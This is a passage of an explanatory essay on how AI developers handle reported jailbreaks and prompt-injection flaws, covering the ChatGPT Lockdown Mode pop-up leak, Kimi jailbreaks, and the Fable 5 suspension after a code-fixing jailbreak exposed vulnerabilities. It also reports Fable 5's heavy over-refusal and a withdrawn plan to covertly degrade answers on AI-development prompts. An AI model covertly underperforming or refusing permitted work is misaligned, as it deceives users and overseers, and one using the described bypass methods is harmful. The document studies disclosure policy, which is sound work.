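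Model extraction, the kind of attack Carlini's team used on OpenAI, was in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71%, and jailbreaks only 27%. Only 48 of the 264 companies mention AI flaws, so these can't be shares of the whole sample. If the 27% is a share of those 48 or of a smaller group, at most 13 companies, about 5% of the sample, had agreed to take jailbreak reports. The ranking of attacks fits the academic cases, where developers made better repairs when the flaw threatened their own secrets.

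The study sorts companies into three profiles. It calls 46 of them "proactive" because they state which AI reports they accept and which they don't. Most of these are model providers. Another 115, mostly makers of generative AI apps, are "silent" and don't mention AI reports. The other 103 are "restrictive" because they reject AI reports or, in 96 cases, have no reporting channel. "Proactive" is a generous label, since a company can earn it by stating clearly that it won't take jailbreaks, though even that is more useful to a researcher than saying nothing.

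Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies. Most concerned harmful or false content, while the policies focused on technical attacks, so researchers are least able to report the kinds of failures that the public hears about most.

The best account of how the largest developers handle private reports is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bug bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A researcher had to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure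 agreement, and let the company grade the report by criteria it didn't publish.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI either had no programme for security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relied on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a jailbreaking method. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The retrained classifier that Peng's team tested did roughly that, though it worked less well on variants it hadn't been trained on.

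xAI told researchers to send problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and, by the time the article appeared at least nine months later, nothing else. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers and does get answers, but he says that the companies dispute the severity of his findings and set their own timetables for acting on them.

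Anthropic handles jailbreaks for cyberattacks much more openly than those for biological weapons. After the American government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the company set up a programme that anyone can use without signing an NDA. The programme pays nothing, but researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains the difference, because jailbreaks for biological weapons are no less serious. If they are right, pressure improved how Anthropic handles reports, as it later seemed to do at Cline.

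### Lockdown Mode, repaired before anyone heard of it

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting in ChatGPT for people who handle sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services, so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI began offering it on personal accounts in June 2026.

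Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at the security company Check Point, found a way to get data out of ChatGPT that Lockdown Mode didn't block. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written, and OpenAI confined these previews to a sandbox, an isolated area with few permissions. But the sandbox allowed pop-up windows, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply inside them. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, an attacker could use these windows to collect a user's messages or show a fake login page. In ChatGPT's older desktop app, the attack only required the user to start chatting with a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had made.

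Check Point reported the flaw, and OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September. The researchers repeated their attack and confirmed that it no longer worked. They published on 5 November, 48 days after the repair, according to *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

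Coordinated disclosure worked about as well here as it can. Attackers got no details while the flaw was open, and someone outside the company checked the fix. But the flaw was in an integration, not the model, so OpenAI could close it by removing permissions. OpenAI still warns that Lockdown Mode reduces the risk of data theft but does not eliminate it.

Check Point had reported other ChatGPT flaws that year with similar results. One was a hidden route out of the area where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described the flaw on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) says the fix followed Check Point's report and that there was no evidence of malicious use. But Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) says OpenAI told Check Point it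 had already found the underlying problem itself. If so, neither publicity nor the private report deserves credit for the fix, though only OpenAI's engineers can know that.

In the other case, a service shared by ChatGPT's agents let someone plant instructions from one account and collect data from another. In Check Point's demonstration, the data included a user's Gmail messages. OpenAI had also fixed this flaw by the time the finding became public in September, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

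Private reports to OpenAI have also gone worse than this. Tenable (2025) first contacted the company on 10 December 2024 about a way to get past ChatGPT's check on links to images. While Tenable was waiting, Rehberger published similar research on his blog, but OpenAI had still not deployed a fix when Tenable published. The company may have become quicker since, or Check Point may prefer to wait for the fix before it publishes.

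### The Kimi models, with no announced repair

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and get them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Geekweek reports that Mindgard told Moonshot in late July and published a description in September, leaving out the key technical details. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC's Chris Vallance that once the jailbreak had worked, the models would talk about any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. Mindgard didn't establish whether the information would have worked in practice, as Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, so the finding helps advertise its services.

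*Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that by 29 September, about two months after the private report, Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. The company may have been working on the problem quietly all along, but outsiders could see no sign of a response until a journalist asked, and Moonshot did not announce a fix.

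Moonshot also told the BBC that in its own tests Kimi generally refused a high proportion of such requests. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer a report of a jailbreak, because tests that use only direct requests can miss one. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a later Kimi model for FAR.AI. It complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they used one simple technique.

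FAR.AI published this on 9 November, more than three months after Mindgard's report. It shows that whatever Moonshot learned from Mindgard's report had not made its next model hard to jailbreak. Moonshot didn't necessarily ignore Mindgard, since the model was different and the technique may have been too.

A repair would also have had limited reach, because Kimi models are open-weight. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, and the developer can't recall the files once they are out (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Mindgard made its report around 27 July, which *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) gives as the latest planned date for releasing Kimi K3's weights. A private report about an open-weight model is most useful before the release, when the developer can still change every copy. After that,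 a complete fix is impossible, and keeping the method secret mainly protects the public from attackers who haven't found it yet.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, and a jailbreak that its finder kept back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreaks got the model to find flaws in other people's code and exploit them on its own, according to the Russian site Mirtesen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Neither account dates the report or describes a change by OpenAI, so readers can't tell from them whether or how quickly OpenAI fixed the flaws.

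The case is still useful because the public learned that the jailbreaks existed without learning how they worked. Project Zero does something similar when it names an affected product a week after reporting a flaw. A researcher who reports a jailbreak through one of the bounties needs the company's consent to disclose that it exists, so a public institute can put pressure on a developer in a way that a bounty hunter can't.

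In July 2026, a month after the Fable 5 suspension, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator also announced a universal jailbreak but did not release it. Researchers usually withhold details to keep them from attackers, but Pliny's stated reason was fear that governments and developers would react with "more model bans" and overcorrection.

Schneier worried that vendors would do too little without public pressure, whereas Pliny worried that pressure would make them overreact. Pliny's decision makes sense if developers are likely to respond to more pressure with a stricter filter or by withdrawing the model, which would mostly hurt ordinary users. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing Chat shows that the fear is reasonable. A researcher who expects such a response may decide that publishing a flaw would do more harm than leaving it open.

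But withholding the details doesn't lead to a better fix. Unless Pliny also sent them to the developer, its engineers had nothing specific to fix, and anyone else who found the same method could still use it. The announcement alone put some pressure on developers, though less than a working demonstration would have. A trustworthy private channel would have addressed Pliny's stated concern, because the developer could have worked on a narrow fix without a government or the press demanding a quick one.

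One researcher's explanation is not evidence of how common this is. But if others reason the same way, the most alarming jailbreaks will be the least likely to appear in public, which adds another selection problem to those in the software studies.

### Repairs that nobody sees

These reports don't yield a single measurable time to fix. The table includes the failed reports to OpenAI and xAI for comparison.

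| Flaw and reporter | Reported | Repaired | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's check on image links (Tenable) | 10 December 2024 | Not by publication | 2025 |
| Universal jailbreak sent to xAI (Barton-Cooper) | October 2025 | No known repair | August 2026 |
| Hidden route out of ChatGPT (Check Point) | No known date | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm (Mindgard) | Late July 2026 | No announced repair | September 2026 |
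| GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI) | No known date | No known date | 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode (Check Point) | No known date | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

When the developer repaired the flaw, the date of the repair is known but the date of the report isn't, so the time between them can't be calculated. The report date is known only in cases where there is no repair to compare it with. This is probably because a researcher whose report has gone unanswered wants readers to know how long the developer had, while a developer that has just repaired a flaw would rather talk about the repair.

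The closest figures on repair time come from flaws in coding agents. The seven repairs with known dates in Rehberger's campaign took a median of 17 days, and the repairs to Cursor's two MCP flaws took 13 and 22 days. All of these were integration flaws that were first reported privately. They show that a private report can lead to a fast repair when an engineer knows what to change, but they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

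Some successful repairs never become public. Those that come through bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks are the most likely to stay hidden, because NDAs cover them. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". Other hidden repairs fix flaws that a company's own staff found, or that were reported by people who had no reason to write about them afterwards. Check Point's cases are public because a security company gains customers by publishing its research. Unlike the Linux kernel's secret fixes, a repair to a hosted model also leaves no patch for outsiders to find.

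Suppose a developer receives 50 private reports, repairs 45 of the flaws within a week and ignores the other five. The researchers whose reports were ignored publish them, and the others don't publish theirs. An outsider sees only the five neglected flaws and concludes that private reporting never works, although it worked 90% of the time. If an NDA covers all 50 reports, the outsider sees nothing, and the developer can call the programme a success whether it repaired 45 flaws or none. The unpublished cases could therefore support either side of the argument.

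### Forms, a published rubric and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose some changes that each developer could make alone. A developer would keep a reporting channel open all year for jailbreaks in every dangerous field. It would publish a rubric for what counts as a severe jailbreak, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

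Developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. A public rubric would help because people would notice if two companies graded the same jailbreak very differently. Anthropic and several other companies have drawn up a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, but other dangerous fields still need one.

The proposal would keep NDAs but narrow them. Researchers still couldn't publish full prompts or harmful answers. They could share their findings with governments and other affected developers, and could describe them publicly in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. The present agreements don't make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may also warn Anthropic. This is a serious gap because some jailbreaks, like the suffixes Zou's team found,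 work on several companies' models.

The larger proposal is a clearing house, an independent body that would accept reports from anyone, grade them against the shared rubric, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would set a limited embargo, help developers share training data for their classifiers, and help the researcher publish afterwards. Participating developers would fund a bounty. The body would also publish how long each developer took to repair its models, which would fill in most of the gaps in the table.

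This would spare researchers from having to find the right person at each company. It might also weaken a perverse incentive that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Acknowledging a dangerous jailbreak creates a record that someone harmed later could use to argue that the company was negligent, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody replies. If an independent body has already recorded the report's delivery, staying silent protects the company much less.

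Sharing a report with more developers makes a leak more likely. If each of five developers had a 3% chance of leaking the details, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one did. The clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal. And it couldn't tell everyone who runs an affected model, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run their own copy.

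Parts of a private reporting system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process for software flaws. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

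CERT/CC had already handled at least one jailbreak. In November 2024, David Kuszmar discovered that he could jailbreak ChatGPT by confusing it about what year it was. He couldn't reach OpenAI directly and eventually reported the flaw through CERT/CC, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. OpenAI then gave CERT/CC a statement thanking him for disclosing his findings, but the jailbreak still worked on the day it became public.

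### What a deadline could mean for a jailbreak

The main objection to better private channels is that they may let vendors delay fixes again. A form makes it easier to send a report, but it doesn't make anyone act on it. If the researcher has also promised not to publish, the developer can wait without public pressure, as Schneier said vendors could before full disclosure.

CERT's history supports the objection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present CERT as the model for a clearing house and date its work from 1988, but vendors could stall it until it adopted the 45-day limit in 2000. They ask for a limited embargo, so their clearing house would avoid CERT's early mistake. But they don't say how many days the embargo should last, and the simpler reforms could easily go ahead without it.

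Developers know that no responsible body would publish a working method for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, even after a 90-day deadline, so the threat of publishing it puts no pressure on them. At the deadline, the body could instead publish the fact that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects, how severe it is and how long the developer has known. Customers and governments would then know whom to question, while attackers would get only a hint that there was something to find. AISI's announcement about GPT-5.6 Sol was close to this kind of disclosure.

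The body would also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as repaired. If it stopped the clock once the reported prompt failed, it would reward cosmetic fixes. It could instead wait until new attacks built by the same method mostly fail, and check that the model still answers harmless questions about the same subject. Because public reports would omit full prompts, the clearing house could keep some variants from the developer and use them for the test, as Zou's team did with its unpublished suffixes.

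## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government pressured Anthropic over a single jailbreak of Fable 5, the company's newest public model. The pressure was much stronger than that of a clearing house, which could do little more to a slow developer than publish how long it had taken. Anthropic withdrew the model from all its users for 19 days and brought it back with a stricter safety classifier. A different jailbreak claim, which its finder made public that same week, led to no known change.

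### From launch to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with safety classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

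The first outcry was over Anthropic's plan to give deliberately worse answers, without telling users, to prompts that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company backed down late on Wednesday evening, the day after the launch.

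Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, who would withhold another jailbreak in July, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described a method that used several AI agents and had supposedly produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

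Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The claim that another model wrote some of the answers is plausible, because users who trigger the fallback get another model's answer. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone extracting dangerous material, but only Anthropic can check those records.

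The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes export controls by notifying a single company. It calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented.

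American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic concluded that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors and a competitor. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to the White House by phone. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the report, and she then described it in a blog post.

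Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), says the researchers took open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to fix it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the patches also showed where the flaws were. The researchers then manually turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

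The bookshop's chatbot made a similar mistake when it kept the novel's ending secret but wrote a play that revealed it. But few customers need that play, while programmers constantly ask AI models to fix code.

It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggests that hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have contributed to the order. If so, Anthropic had Amazon's report before 12 June. If Amazon tested the public version, Anthropic had the report for at most three days.

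### Publicity and state power in the same week

Anthropic faced three kinds of criticism between Tuesday and Friday, and responded to each differently.

| | Hidden limits | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Public complaints from researchers and developers | Public posts and screenshots | Government order with penalties |
| Anthropic's view of the finding | Withdrew the policy | Not a real jailbreak | Narrow and minor |
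| First response | Reversal in about a day | Denial | Both models off the same day |
| Change to jailbreak safeguards | Not applicable | None known | New classifier, announced after 18 days |

Anthropic said that neither jailbreak finding gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, yet it announced a repair for only one. The government's suspension order explains the difference, since Anthropic's own view of the two findings was much the same. The hypothetical vendor in the economic studies received some complaints and lost some reputation each day a flaw stayed open. Anthropic lost all its sales of Fable 5 each day of the suspension, and only the government could end it. A company in that position will probably make whatever repair the government wants, even one it considers unnecessary.

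Amazon's report also gave the engineers more to work with, because it described a technique they could repeat. Pliny had offered screenshots, some of them apparently of another model. A report as clear as Amazon's might have led to a new classifier even without an order, though later. Anthropic may also have trained its classifiers on Pliny's examples without announcing it.

Eighteen days is not especially fast. The dated repairs in Rehberger's campaign took a median of 17 days without government involvement, although they fixed integration flaws rather than a jailbreak. The order's immediate effect was the suspension, which counts as an effective change because a suspended model cannot be jailbroken. Cline similarly deleted its agent, but no customer had depended on that agent.

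Publicity about the hidden limits brought the quickest policy change that week. To end the dispute, Anthropic only had to reverse a decision, and the complaints came from its own users, whereas complaints about a jailbreak seldom do.

Once the order was in force, security professionals directed publicity at the government instead. Moussouris published the flaw to show how ordinary it was, rather than to embarrass the vendor, as researchers normally do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe had signed it by 15 June. The controls ended 15 days later, but nothing shows that the letter hastened this.

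### The government's case and the objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, defended the order on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

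Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon and then calling a way around the guardrails minor. His complaint is reasonable, and a list of uses that Anthropic published in July supports him on one point. It includes writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and the model had written one for Amazon's researchers. Officials also couldn't be sure on 12 June how much more the technique might unlock.

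A second reported motive is harder to assess. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through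 a transparent process set out in law.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June suspension and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Senator Warner questioned the motive for the suspension, pointing to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the suspension was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

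Moussouris and the letter's other signatories were more concerned about defenders, who had lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code the same way Fable 5 did. Moussouris wrote that defence improves when defenders "find the same bugs attackers find and fix them faster".

The Decoder suggested that the government might be demanding the impossible, since nobody knows how to make a language model that can't be jailbroken. But according to Sacks, officials had asked for a fix to one jailbreak, which was possible. A standard under which any jailbreak justified a recall would be impossible to meet, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the letter which standard applied.

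The way the government lifted the order suggests that it cared about who used the models as well as what they could do. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept Fable 5 barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls four days later, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means a product reaching people who shouldn't have it.

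That fits Sacks's promise to lift the order after a repair, but the government also got commitments that went well beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW reported. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

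### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

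The 99% figure covers repeats of the published attack, which are the first step in testing whether a fix is cosmetic. Anthropic gives no figure for new attacks built by the same method, such as requesting a different routine programming task that requires the model to find the flaw first. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, tried the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That general verdict doesn't confirm the 99%, but it suggests that the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards the government had found inadequate in June. In July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Amazon's narrow technique wouldn't have counted as one.

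Anthropic also checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the security professionals' letter makes a similar claim about reviewing code.

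If Anthropic is right, the repair did little for security, because a blocked attacker could get the same help from another model. It also inconvenienced programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although its July list of uses names debugging and fixing simple or already known flaws as benign work that the classifiers aren't meant to block.

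Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but doing so did weaken the model for defenders, as she expected.

### Whether Fable 5 became less restrictive

Fable 5 was already refusing many requests before the government intervened. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Stamos's letter says the protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

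So the suspension added to Fable 5's existing over-refusal. Nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much, since the company published no refusal rates for coding before and after the change. With so many users, even a small increase means many more refusals, as in the earlier example of a million requests. In a later post, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

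Anthropic has since loosened a different classifier. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model in the company's own testing. Users should notice the change mostly on everyday subjects such as lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

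The method resembled Anthropic's earlier work on constitutional classifiers. Staff rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts for comments, and then retrained the classifier. Anthropic says waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It had planned from the start to launch with an imprecise one and refine it, whereas Microsoft had to come up with its five-turn limit in a few days.

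Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic admits that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research, but a separate verification programme gives life scientists access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

None of this reversed the change that followed the suspension. Anthropic had chosen to add the biology classifier itself, before the order. It promised to reduce the coding classifier's false alarms too, but has announced no comparable improvement. It may be more cautious with that classifier because loosening it too far could let through the technique that led to the suspension. If so, a restriction made to satisfy a government may last longer than one a developer chose for itself, even when it protects against less harm.

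### Anthropic's severity scale

During the suspension, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that people know what to deal with first.

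In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
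- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

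The sum of the scores determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers something new and been rated above CJS-0. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the capability gain is 0 and the result is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

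On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. The technique was very easy to discover, but scoring would have stopped before that was considered. Sacks would presumably have disputed the first score, because he thought the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities. With the scale, the two sides could at least have seen what they disagreed about and tested it by giving the same code to other models.

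### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists four factors that closely match Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but finds no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

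The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3, groups the factors into severity and likelihood, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. To get the top score for scope, it must work across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned.

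Capability gain also sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. A jailbreak that adds little to what attackers can already do therefore can't get a high rating just because anyone could use it. Anthropic's scale caps the rating this way only when the gain is 0, and otherwise lets reviewers raise the level at their discretion. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

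The framework is still a draft. The Forum set 21 December 2026 as the deadline for comments and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. Like Anthropic's scale, the framework covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so it couldn't be used to grade the biological weapons answers that Mindgard said it got from Kimi.

### Who would do the scoring

A score could restrain a government only if officials trusted the people who assigned it. In June, Anthropic told the government that the jailbreak was minor, and officials didn't believe the company, so a CJS-0 label from it would have added little. A finding from CAISI that other models could do the same thing might have been more persuasive, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. But Lutnick could act without consulting other agencies or giving reasons, and neither framework can change that.

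Barton-Cooper and Gleave pointed out that developers have a reason to score jailbreaks low. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level does little to prevent this, because the developer assigns the four scores itself and can be lenient. It has the most room with capability gain, because it can choose which other tools to compare its model with, and one competitor with weak safeguards may be enough to bring the gain down to 0. If several developers release equally dangerous models at about the same time, each can point to the others and call its own jailbreaks informational. The appeal to an independent expert that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed would help, but Anthropic's draft doesn't include one.

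Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to each jailbreak. Because discoverability counts toward the score, publishing a jailbreak raises it. A jailbreak could therefore get a higher level and a faster response once it is public than while a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since more attackers can use a public technique. It also matches how Schneier said vendors behaved. A researcher whose private report had received a low score could raise it by publishing.

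## Competition between developers and a public ranking of safeguards

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that other companies' models could do the same things. That defence only works while competitors share the flaw, so the pressure on a developer depends partly on what its competitors have fixed. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published a ranking that let anyone compare developers' safeguards.

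### How competition could help or hurt

Competition lets customers who hear about a flaw switch to another developer, though switching doesn't help if every model has the same flaw. Competition can also discourage repairs. A developer racing to release a model may cut its testing short, and one that tightens its filter may lose users to a competitor whose model refuses fewer requests.

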